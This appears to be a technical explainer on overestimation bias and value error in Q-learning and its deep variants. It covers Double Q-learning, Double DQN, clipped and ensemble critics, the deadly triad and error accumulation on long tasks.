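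Thrun and Schwartz worked out when such growth would mislead the agent. Their example has a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, which is how a greedy agent finds its way there. Inflation grows with each step away. If every backup adds c, the values rise with distance whenever

γ > 1/(1 + c),

and the agent then has no reason to approach the goal. With five actions and errors between −0.1 and 0.1, c is about 0.067, so learning should fail if γ is above about 0.94. Even a single inflated backup can be enough on a long path, because neighbouring values differ so little. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that the errors must stay below about 0.0094 for any discount factor to work.

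They tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The method that performed best overall stopped learning at γ = 0.98, the highest discount factor they tried. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. A high discount factor can also cause other difficulties, so these failures alone don't confirm the theory.

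The 2025 paper *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* reports a more direct test, in which random noise with an average of zero was added to the Q-values inside the training target. Q-learning then settled on values above the optimal ones. This kind of noise has no systematic effect on a target that averages over actions instead of taking the maximum, so the maximum must have caused the bias.

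Theory for Q-learning with a table gives similar results. According to *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021), if the initial errors are zero on average, the expected values never fall below the optimal ones. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate upper limits for positive and negative errors, and the limit for positive errors can shrink more slowly. An action whose value is too high is more likely to become the maximum and affect other estimates than one whose value is too low. These are only upper limits, so positive errors need not last longer in every run, though they did in the examples Lee constructed.

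Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested Q-learning on roulette, giving the agent a choice between 170 one-dollar bets and walking away with $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all the actions, with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, the values were about $9.60, still far too high. Q-learning with a table eventually converges to the correct values, but 100,000 rounds were nowhere near enough.

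### Two baselines, and deliberate optimism

The derivations above compare an estimate with the optimal value Q∗. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead compare estimates with the return of the network's own greedy policy. Because no policy does better than the optimal one, an estimate that exceeds Q∗ also exceeds the greedy policy's return, but an estimate can exceed that return without exceeding Q∗.

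Take the earlier network whose errors make the robot recharge a full battery forever, and suppose that it correctly recharges a low battery.

| Action on a charged battery | Estimate | Optimal value | Return under the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 94 | 100 | 19 |
| Recharge | 96 | 90 | 0 |

The estimate for working is 6 points below the optimal value but 75 points above what the robot would earn by working once and then following its greedy policy. In roulette, the optimal value of a bet is −$0.05, because the best plan after any bet is to walk away. The greedy policy keeps betting, so under that policy a bet is worth −0.053/0.05, or about −$1.06.

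Someone deciding whether to use a policy needs the second baseline, which is the return the policy will produce. But the estimates can differ from that return for reasons other than the maximization bias. For example, the robot's estimate of 94 is too high by this baseline only because the robot makes a mistake later.

Overestimation also differs from the optimism designers sometimes add on purpose. An agent can explore by giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as it gains experience. But the maximization bias can inflate the values of actions the agent has tried many thousands of times. In roulette, a starting value of $0 was already optimistic, since every bet loses money on average, and Q-learning then raised the values further with experience.

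The bias can still help exploration when the part of the problem with noisy rewards happens to be the better part. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Maxmin Q-learning* with a small problem where the agent first chooses between right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, and left, which leads to a state with eight actions. Each action gives a random reward that varies by up to 1 point around the same average, and this randomness inflates the estimated value of going left. When the average was 0.1, left was the correct choice, and Q-learning found the best policy faster than the methods designed to reduce its bias. When the average was −0.1, left was wrong, and Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, was the fastest.

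### DQN's overestimation on Atari games

Atari games are in some ways a favourable setting for Q-learning. They are deterministic, so the rewards add no noise, and a deep network is flexible enough to represent complicated values. Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to know whether DQN overestimates action values even there.

During training they regularly let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value from each step. After training they ran the best policy from the run for several episodes and calculated the discounted return it earned from each state it visited. They used the same discount factor and clipped rewards as in training, so the returns could be compared directly with the predicted values. Their detailed plots show six training runs per game. Without bias, the predicted values would match the returns by the end of training.

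In all 49 games, DQN predicted higher returns than its policy actually earned, by amounts that varied widely. That comparison alone does not identify the cause. Double DQN changes only how the target is computed, using one set of weights to choose the action and another to evaluate it. Its predictions were much closer to the returns, which suggests that taking the maximum contributes to the overestimation. It also scored higher overall.

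In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the overestimation was so extreme that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted the values on a logarithmic scale. DQN's scores in both games fell as its values began to climb. The timing alone doesn't show that overestimation lowered the scores, since unstable training could have caused both. But Double DQN was much more stable in the same games, and van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation caused the drop in DQN's scores.

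DQN also slightly overestimated values in Pong, yet it played optimally. Inflated values therefore predict the score poorly, but they do not necessarily mean that the policy is bad.

### When the bias changes the policy

The maximization bias changes the greedy action only if it affects the actions unequally. For example, suppose that one action leads to a state worth 10, where a single action is clearly best, and another leads to a state worth 9.5, where 18 actions are equally good. With independent errors between −1 and 1, the maximum estimate averages 10 in the first state and about 10.4 in the second. A greedy agent will therefore tend to choose the action that leads to the worse state, because the maximum there is taken over more noisy estimates.

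The bias is also uneven when some actions end the episode and others continue it. When an action ends the episode, its target is the reward alone, with no maximum to inflate it. In roulette, the values of the 170 bets were within 4 cents of each other, so the bias hardly affected the choice between them. But it raised all of them far above the value of walking away, which stayed at the correct $0. A greedy agent with these values would gamble forever. The same problem could occur in any task where the agent can stop or hand over to a person, if stopping ends the episode and the other actions continue it.

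An agent that is still learning chooses overvalued actions more often, so it gathers more data about them, and van Hasselt noted that this can reduce the overestimation. Meanwhile, the agent spends time on actions that are not worth repeating. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct its estimates this way, and errors about actions missing from the data are a further problem.

The Atari measurements cannot show directly whether the bias was uneven, because they average the value of the highest-rated action over many states and do not compare the errors of different actions within a state. Asterix and Pong fit the explanation, since a large bias can vary more between actions than a slight one. Pong may also have many moments when the choice of action hardly matters, since its greedy actions kept changing late in training with no apparent loss of performance.

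The size of the overestimation does not reliably indicate how good the policy is. In 2010, Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on a small grid world with very noisy rewards. After 10,000 steps, the two were about equally wrong about the value of the starting state, but Double Q-learning had clearly better policies. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments on Atari games, changes that reduced overestimation further did not always raise the scores, partly because they also affected how well the network learned.

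## Methods that correct overestimation

One way to correct maximization bias is to choose the action with one set of value estimates and take its value from another. If the two sets have independent errors, an overestimate in the first set does not carry over to the value taken from the second.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt built an algorithm on this idea in 2010. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and after each step it picks one of them at random to update. The target for table A is

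y = r + γ Q_B(s′, argmax Q_A(s′, a′)).

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of value estimates, A and B. To update A, it finds the next action with the highest value in A, then uses that action's value from B. To update B, it swaps the two tables' roles. It uses each transition to update only one table, so the two sets of estimates come from separate experience. The agent chooses its actions using the average of both tables, so its choices still draw on all its data.

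For example, suppose one action is worth 50 and another is worth 46, and every estimate is either 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The worse action ranks first only when its estimate is 51 and the other is 45, which happens a quarter of the time. The maximum from a single table then averages

0.5 × 55 + 0.25 × 51 + 0.25 × 45 = 51.5,

which is 1.5 too high. With a second table to evaluate the chosen action, the average is

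0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 46 = 49,

which is 1 too low. The second table is right on average about either action, but the first table sometimes selects the worse one. The double estimate is therefore a weighted average of the true values, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of them. Van Hasselt proved that it falls short whenever an inferior action has some chance of selection.

When all actions are equally good, the double estimate is unbiased because it cannot select an inferior one. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates most in this case. In the roulette experiment, where nearly all bets have the same value, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly. However, it requires a second table, and each table receives about half as many updates. The proof assumes that the two tables have independent errors, which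 is only roughly true because each table trains on values from the other.

### Double DQN

DQN already has a second set of weights in its target network, and van Hasselt and colleagues used it as the second estimator. Written in the same form, the two targets are

DQN: y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ⁻); θ⁻)

Double DQN: y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

DQN selects and evaluates the next action with the old weights θ⁻, while Double DQN selects it with the current weights θ and evaluates it with θ⁻. In the earlier example of one DQN update, the target network's outputs at 31 per cent charge were 40 for working and 80 for recharging, which gave a target of 91. If the current network also ranks recharging first, Double DQN's target is 91 too. If it ranks working first, the target is 19 + 0.9 × 40 = 55.

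For the same pair of networks, Double DQN's target is never higher than DQN's, and it is lower only when the two networks give their highest values to different actions. Just after the procedure copies the weights, the networks are identical, so Double DQN makes no correction. Policy churn soon changes which action the current network ranks highest in many states, and the networks then differ. Double DQN adds little computation because it needs no additional network and only one more pass through the current one for each next state.

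In the original comparison on 49 Atari games, replacing DQN with Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent and the mean from 241 to 330 per cent. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept the settings that DeepMind had tuned for DQN and changed only the target, so the better target probably explains the improvement. In the harder test with starting positions from human games, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4 per cent. It reached 116.7 per cent after some tuning, which included updating the target network a third as often so that it differed more from the current one.

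Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both methods scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Road Runner the score rose from 233 to 617 per cent of the human level, while in Centipede it fell from 63 to 21 per cent.

### Training two Q-functions

Double DQN still depends on the quality of its target network, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The target network is an older copy of the current network, so the two tend to make the same errors. If both overvalue an action, Double DQN selects it and uses the inflated value.

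Nagarajan and colleagues trained Double DQN five times on each of 57 Atari games to measure how much overestimation remains. Double DQN overestimated its own policy's returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward.

Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two Q-functions, as the 2010 algorithm did. In the main version, these are two output layers on one shared network, and each has its own target copy. The target for the first output layer is

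y₁ = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻),

and exchanging the subscripts gives the target for the other. Each output layer trains on its own random batch from a common replay buffer. The procedure updates both layers every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its single Q-function every four.

Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Performance here means the average score over the whole of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final play. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 31 per cent higher, but training was 11 per cent slower.

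Deep Double Q-learning's less frequent updates do not seem to explain these results. Double DQN did not improve when Nagarajan and colleagues halved its update rate. When they doubled the rate for Deep Double Q-learning, its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

They also tested how much of the network the two Q-functions should share.

| Shared by the two Q-functions | Remaining bias | Interquartile mean compared with Double DQN |
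|---|---|---|
| Everything except the output layer | usually positive | 31% higher |
| Only the layers that process the image | smaller, often negative | 32% higher |
| Nothing | lowest, often negative | 23% higher |

Fully separate networks had the most independent errors and the lowest value estimates, but they improved the scores least and made training 25 per cent slower. Giving each Q-function its own half-size replay buffer lowered the estimates further. In a test on 11 games, this brought the shared network's average bias close to zero but slightly reduced its score. Separate buffers substantially reduced the score of the separate networks. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that each Q-function must generalise better when the two are trained on different data, and that shared layers make this easier.

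### The lower of two critics

A robot's motor can apply any torque within a range, so an algorithm can't choose an action by comparing the Q-values of a short list. Actor-critic methods handle such tasks with two kinds of network. The actor outputs an action, and the critic estimates its Q-value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values, which favours actions whose values are overestimated, much as taking a maximum does.

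Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured clear overestimation on simulated robots. Double DQN's correction helped little because the actor changes slowly, which leaves the current and target networks too similar. Two actors and two critics, trained as in Double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Their algorithm, TD3, therefore trains two critics on the same target and uses the lower value:

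y = r + γ min[ Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the actor's action and both values come from target networks. Suppose the two estimates have independent errors, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The smaller of the two errors averages −1/3, so the minimum underestimates the true value on average, even though each critic is right on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation. The actor tends to avoid undervalued actions, so their errors spread less through later targets than the errors of overvalued actions do. Lee's separate limits for positive and negative errors in table-based Q-learning fit this argument, although they are only upper limits. The method requires a second critic. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a milder version that mixes the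 minimum of the two critics' estimates with their average. With equal weights, the bias in this example would be −1/6.

Lan and colleagues adapted the minimum to problems with a list of actions. Their Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of every action value, takes the lowest one for each action and then takes the maximum over the actions. The minimum lowers the target and the maximum raises it. If M actions are equally good and the errors are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the net bias before discounting is

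1 − 2 × [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [M/(M + 1/N)].

The formula gives these values:

| Number of actions | 1 estimate | 2 estimates | 4 estimates | 8 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.19 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.13 | −0.31 |

The best number of estimates therefore depends on both the number of actions and the state, because the row for a single action applies where one action is far better than the rest. With two estimates, the value of a state with 18 equally good actions is 0.59 too high, while the value of a state with one clearly best action is 0.33 too low. The difference between these errors is 0.92, slightly larger than the 0.89 for ordinary Q-learning, so an agent could still wrongly favour the state with 18 equally good actions.

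Maxmin Q-learning has to store N Q-functions, and the user has to choose N. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, each update trained only one Q-function, so each received a fraction of the updates. The method performed well with noisy rewards. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, very noisy rewards prevented ordinary Q-learning from reaching the goal within 5,000 steps. Double Q-learning still had runs of more than 400 steps after many episodes, while Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable.

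### Averages and random ensembles

Averaging several value estimates before taking the maximum reduces their noise and therefore the bias. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) computes the target from the average of the last K copies of the network. The paper shows that this reduces the variance of the values by at least a factor of K in a simplified model where errors at different stages of training are uncorrelated. Successive copies come from the same network, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

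Averaging K estimates requires K times as many network passes for each target, but the number of gradient updates stays the same. Training K separate networks would multiply all the computation for learning by K. Lan and colleagues point out that averaging never removes the upward bias completely, because any finite number of estimates leaves some noise.

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines averaging with a minimum. In its method, REDQ, ten critics train towards the same target, which uses the lower value from two critics chosen at random. The actor trains on the average of all ten. For a tabular version, Chen and colleagues proved that the bias an update adds depends on how many critics enter the minimum, but not on the size of the ensemble. A designer can therefore add critics to reduce the variance without making the target more pessimistic,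 whereas in Maxmin Q-learning every additional estimate lowers the target.

On simulated robots, REDQ had a small negative bias for most of training. It performed 20 rounds of updates for each step in the environment, to learn from as little interaction as possible. With ten critics, that is 200 critic updates per step, compared with two in soft actor-critic, the standard method it builds on. To reduce this computation, later work used smaller ensembles, including *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

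### Learning the distribution of returns

A Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the returns vary. An action that always yields a return of 50 has the same Q-value as one that yields 0 or 100 with equal probability. Distributional value learning trains a network to predict how likely each possible return is.

In a common version, the network outputs 25 numbers for each action instead of one. These numbers, called atoms, represent evenly spaced quantiles of the return, and their average is the Q-value. To form the targets, the procedure multiplies each of the next action's atoms by γ and adds the reward. The loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90 per cent quantile, each point by which the atom is too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and each point by which it is too high adds 0.1, so the atom settles where about 90 per cent of the targets lie below it.

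Learning a distribution of returns does not by itself remove the maximization bias, because a greedy policy still chooses the action with the highest average, but it does allow a more precise correction. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov et al., 2020) pools the atoms from several critics and discards the highest ones before computing the target. If the atoms are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, their average is 40, and dropping the top one lowers it to 25. With five critics of 25 atoms each, a typical choice is to drop ten of the 125, or 8 per cent. The method truncates only the training targets, and the actor still learns from the full average.

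Kuznetsov and colleagues compared truncation with averages and minimums in a problem with one state, where they knew the true values. Truncation had the lowest bias and variance. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, it scored about 18,100, compared with 15,100 for TD3 and 12,400 for soft actor-critic. However, truncation requires extra computation and adds a setting to tune, the number of dropped atoms. They chose this number separately for each robot, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried to automate that choice.

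The remaining bias can be positive or negative, depending on how many atoms the designer drops. Truncation can also lower the value of an action whose returns are truly random, even if the network has learned their distribution perfectly. If the highest of five atoms is dropped, an action that always returns 40 keeps its value, while one that returns 10, 20, 30, 40 or 100 with equal probability falls from 40 to 25. This may suit a cautious designer, but it replaces the goal of maximising average return with a more risk-averse one.

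*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) still uses this technique, training two distributional critics and discarding the highest samples from each when forming the target.

### Large action sets

The corrections become harder to get right as the number of actions grows. In a 2026 study of large action sets, Li and colleagues tested several methods on the problem described earlier, in which every action is worth zero, so the highest value at the end of training should have been zero. Every method except ordinary Q-learning kept two tables.

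| Method | 40 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 32.8 | 39.6 |
| Double Q-learning | −40.2 | −53.5 |
| Averaged Q-learning | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Maxmin Q-learning | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Shortlist of 4 | −2.4 | −14.9 |
| Shortlist of 6 | 8.1 | −0.6 |

Double Q-learning's large underestimates are surprising, since van Hasselt's proof predicts no bias when all actions are equally good. Li and colleagues attribute them to growing disagreement between the two tables. The way the agent collected data may also have contributed. Every action received the same number of updates in the roulette experiment, but here the agent mostly repeated actions that looked good, so an action with unlucky early rewards could keep its low value for a long time. The proof's assumption of independent, unbiased estimates may therefore not hold.

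The last two rows of the table show Li and colleagues' method. It uses one table of value estimates to shortlist the K highest-valued actions, then takes the maximum of the second table's values for those actions. If K is 1, this is Double Q-learning. If K equals the number of actions, the target uses an ordinary maximum, so the bias moves from negative to positive as K grows. The best K in this problem was about 3 for 20 actions and 6 for 80. The method needs two tables of value estimates and a good choice of K.

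The evidence from deep networks is weaker. Li and colleagues used six small games and multiplied the number of actions by 20 or 40, because the original action sets were not large. A set enlarged this way may behave differently from one with hundreds of distinct actions. They also tried seven values of K in each game and reported the best, which makes the method look better than it would with K fixed in advance. In Asterix, the method scored 8.60 with K = 3 but only 0.98 with K = 2, while plain DQN scored 5.61.

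### Bias and the quality of the policy

Correcting large overestimates can improve a policy, as Double DQN's gains show, but a method with less bias doesn't always produce a better policy. In Li and colleagues' version of Asterix, plain DQN outscored every existing correction they tested, including Double DQN, which scored 3.47. Maxmin DQN scored only 3.16, although Maxmin had the smallest bias of the existing methods in the tabular test.

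Underestimation can also keep an agent from finding a good option. In Lan and colleagues' small problem, when the noisy left side was slightly better on average, Double Q-learning undervalued that side so much that it settled on the wrong policy. Maxmin Q-learning made progress towards the correct policy with every number of estimates they tried.

Average bias is an incomplete measure because only uneven errors change the greedy action. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much the bias varied across the states and actions the agent encountered, and argue that this variation matters as much as the average. On a simulated four-legged robot, soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step had a very uneven bias and learned poorly. Averaging the critics made the bias more even, after which performance improved considerably faster. REDQ had the most even bias of the three and learned fastest.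 The three methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot prove that a more even bias caused the faster learning.

The least biased versions of Deep Double Q-learning did not have the best scores, possibly because of side effects on learning. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) similarly criticizes work on overestimation for concentrating on the target and neglecting other influences on learning. Nagarajan and colleagues generally recommend the version with a shared network, even though it overestimates more than the other two, because it is simple and works well across many games.

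## Values that diverge and errors that build up over long tasks

Maximization bias requires noisy estimates and a choice between actions, but values can also go wrong without either. In some problems, every update pushes a network's values further from the truth, even though the rewards are known exactly and each state has only one action.

Value estimates can diverge when a learning method combines three features. With function approximation, states share weights, so updating one state also changes the values of others. With bootstrapping, those changed values enter later training targets. With off-policy data, the method may seldom update the states whose values the targets use, so errors there persist. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call this combination the deadly triad. DQN has all three features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DQN's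 replay buffer and target network as practical aids to stability, without a mathematical guarantee.

### A two-state example

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the best-known small example of diverging value estimates in 1997. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues used it to introduce their experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The estimates share a single weight w, with w as the estimate for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so both are correct when w = 0.

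Suppose training updates only state 1. Its target is 0 + γ × 2w and its current value is w, so with step size α the weight changes by

α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w.

If γ is above 1/2, the change has the same sign as w, so w moves away from zero. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 1, the target is 1.8. The update raises w to 1.08, but this also raises the target to 1.944, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200.

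Removing any one of the three features stops the growth. In a table, the value of state 1 would rise to 1.8 and stay there, because updating it would not change the value of state 2. With actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, the target would be 0 and w would shrink. On-policy data would include updates to state 2. If state 2 leads back to itself, each of those updates changes w by 2α(0.9 × 2w − 2w) = −0.4αw, compared with +0.8αw for an update to state 1. An agent moving through these states spends most of its time in state 2, so w shrinks to zero. If the training data instead contain both states equally often, w still grows whenever γ is above 5/6.

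The guarantee for tables does not extend to networks. In a table, a full round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A network usually cannot represent the updated values exactly, so it is fitted to them approximately. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a blog post, explains that this fitting step can enlarge errors by more than the update shrinks them. In the same example, starting from w = 1, the two values are 1 and 2, and a full update turns both into 1.8. The closest fit of the form (w, 2w) is 1.08 and 2.16, so the largest error goes from 2 to 1.8 and then up to 2.16. A larger network can fit the updated values more closely, but that does not guarantee that the update and the fit together reduce the error.

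A target network only slows the growth. While the target network's copy of w is fixed at 1, w approaches 1.8, and after the next copy, w approaches 3.24. Over ten copies, w can grow by a factor of up to 357. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that adding a second trainable weight makes more difference. When they set the values to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and trained both w and u, the values first grew as if they would diverge and then returned to zero.

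### How often deep Q-networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to find out whether deep networks behave like this. They combined four training targets, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven replay schemes, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on every game. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the standard length.

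With the usual Atari settings, no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value. Soft divergence occurs when estimates exceed this limit but don't grow forever. It was common, though no run diverged without limit. Estimates often jumped above a million and then usually fell back below 100, much as they did in the example with two weights.

The four training targets differ in which weights choose the next action and which supply its value.

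| Target | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse Double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (standard DQN) | target network | target network | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

Separating the choice of action from its evaluation reduced the rate of divergence from 61 to 33 per cent, even though the value still came from the network being trained. Taking the value from the target network reduced the rate further. Overestimation and the deadly triad therefore seem to reinforce each other.

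The length of the return mattered even more. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′)

Here sₙ is the state n steps later. The estimate now has weight γⁿ instead of γ, and it is for a more distant state, whose value the update is less likely to change by accident. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94 per cent of runs with one-step returns and in 21 per cent with ten-step returns.

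With plain Q-learning, the divergence rate rose from 53 per cent for small networks to 67 per cent for larger ones, while with Double Q-learning it stayed at about 10 per cent for all sizes. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because they can behave more like lookup tables. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often, which moves the training data further from what the agent experiences. The strongest prioritisation raised the divergence rate from 52 to 77 per cent for Q-learning and from 2 to 23 per cent for Double Q-learning.

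Settings with unrealistic values generally scored worse, but under some Q-learning settings, values reached around 1,000 and agents still played reasonably well, presumably because the order of the actions by value remained roughly right. The highest-scoring setting used the plain Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

### How small errors add up

Values can also become badly wrong without any runaway growth. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive how this happens in a task of H steps with no discounting. Follow a fixed policy through a deterministic task, and let Qₜ be the estimated value at step t. The residual eₜ is the mismatch between this value and its one-step target:

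eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values have no mismatch. Subtracting them shows that the error at step t is eₜ plus the error at step t + 1. Repeating this until the end of the task, where the value is known, gives

error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}.

In a task of 1,000 steps where every residual is 0.1 in size, the mean squared residual, which training minimises, is 0.01 whatever the residuals' signs. Without discounting, the value of the starting state is wrong by 100 if all the residuals have the same sign. If their signs are random, they partly cancel and the typical error is 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the two errors to about 10 and 0.7.

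*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests how errors build up over long tasks using a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the end. The researchers trained one DQN with one-step returns and another with 64-step returns, on data that covered all the states evenly. The correct values are the same for both, but with 64-step returns, information from the end passes through 64 times fewer estimates.

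The two networks had similar training errors, but the one-step network's values were much less accurate, especially in states far from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock grew longer. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues ran a modified version of the test and found that the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold when they lengthened the lock from 512 to 4,096 states. If the residuals had stayed the same size, having eight times as many would have raised the total error by a factor of about 3 if their signs were random, and by a factor of 8 if they all had the same sign. The residuals therefore probably grew too, or a million updates were too few to carry the values all the way back from the end.

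More data did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included rearranging cubes and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at rearranging the cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not enough. The data probably did not cause the failures, since the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data generated by the same scripts.

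Errors in bootstrapped values cannot explain all of these failures, because two of the four methods do not bootstrap. One of those two only imitates the recorded actions, and it also failed with the cubes. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks are also hard for the policy, which has to learn a complicated link between distant goals and immediate actions. In their tests, multi-step returns improved results on many tasks with no change to the network. Only two-level policies, in which one part picks a subgoal and the other works towards it, made any progress with the cubes, and no method mastered all four tasks.

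### The cost of longer returns

An n-step return depends on what the agent did next, even if that was a mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot works on a charged battery and earns 19 points, then randomly explores by working again, which earns 30 points and shuts it down. The two-step target for its first action is 19 + 0.9 × 30 = 46. A one-step target would give the correct value, 100, if the value for recharging is right.

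Xu and colleagues combine both problems in one approximate formula:

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

L is the mean squared residual, and A is how many points the average recorded action loses compared with the policy's own choice. For H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, one-step returns give an error of about 3.2. Ten-step returns reduce the error to about 1.3 if A is 0.001, but increase it to about 9 if A is 0.01. On the combination lock, 64-step learning failed as soon as the data contained any wrong actions, even when 88 per cent of the recorded sequences had none.

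Their own method chooses the length separately for each target. It continues past a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 49 per cent for the best fixed length they tested. Of the targets, 77 per cent covered one step, and none covered more than six of the 16 available, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. The method still relies on the network's ranking of actions, and it succeeded only 28 per cent of the time in the giant humanoid maze.

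*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) uses recorded rewards as a lower limit on value estimates instead of a target. The robot's mistaken sequence earned 46 points, so its first action, followed by the best later actions, must be worth at least 46. The method therefore leaves an estimate of 85 alone but applies a penalty that raises an estimate of 30. A similar penalty lowers a later estimate that is too high to be consistent with an earlier one. When outcomes are random, a lucky sequence can set the limit too high, although the method matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level tested.

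In the giant humanoid maze, every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step learning, the average estimated value rose above zero and reached more than 900. With the penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

| Method in the giant humanoid maze | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step returns | 0% |
| 4-step returns (best fixed length) | 38.4% |
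| 64-step returns | 6.1% |
| One-step returns with penalties over 64 steps | 75.7% |

### Can Q-learning scale to long tasks?

Seohong Park drew a broader conclusion from the billion-transition study in a blog post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*. Park calls a method scalable if more data and computation let it solve longer and harder tasks, not just more tasks of the same difficulty. Park believes that current Q-learning doesn't scale in this sense to tasks that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions, because errors in its targets accumulate. Next-word prediction doesn't have this problem, because its targets are words that someone actually wrote.

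Park also notes that AlphaGo, the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five and the reinforcement learning behind language models all relied on methods other than Q-learning, most of which need fresh data from the current policy. Park calls this evidence anecdotal, and it is the weaker part of the case. Fresh data are easy to collect for a board game or a language model, so the developers had less reason to use Q-learning. A scalable form of Q-learning would be valuable for robots, where fresh data are hard to collect.

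Some readers suggested instead that Q-learning may need far too much data, because the number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the length of a task, whereas an on-policy method only has to learn about states near its own path. A Hacker News commenter, elchananHaas, replied that the number of states matters only if they have no pattern for a network to learn, and blamed the maximum for amplifying noise at every step. The combination lock supports Park, because its number of states grows only in proportion to its length and the 64-step network did much better with the same states.

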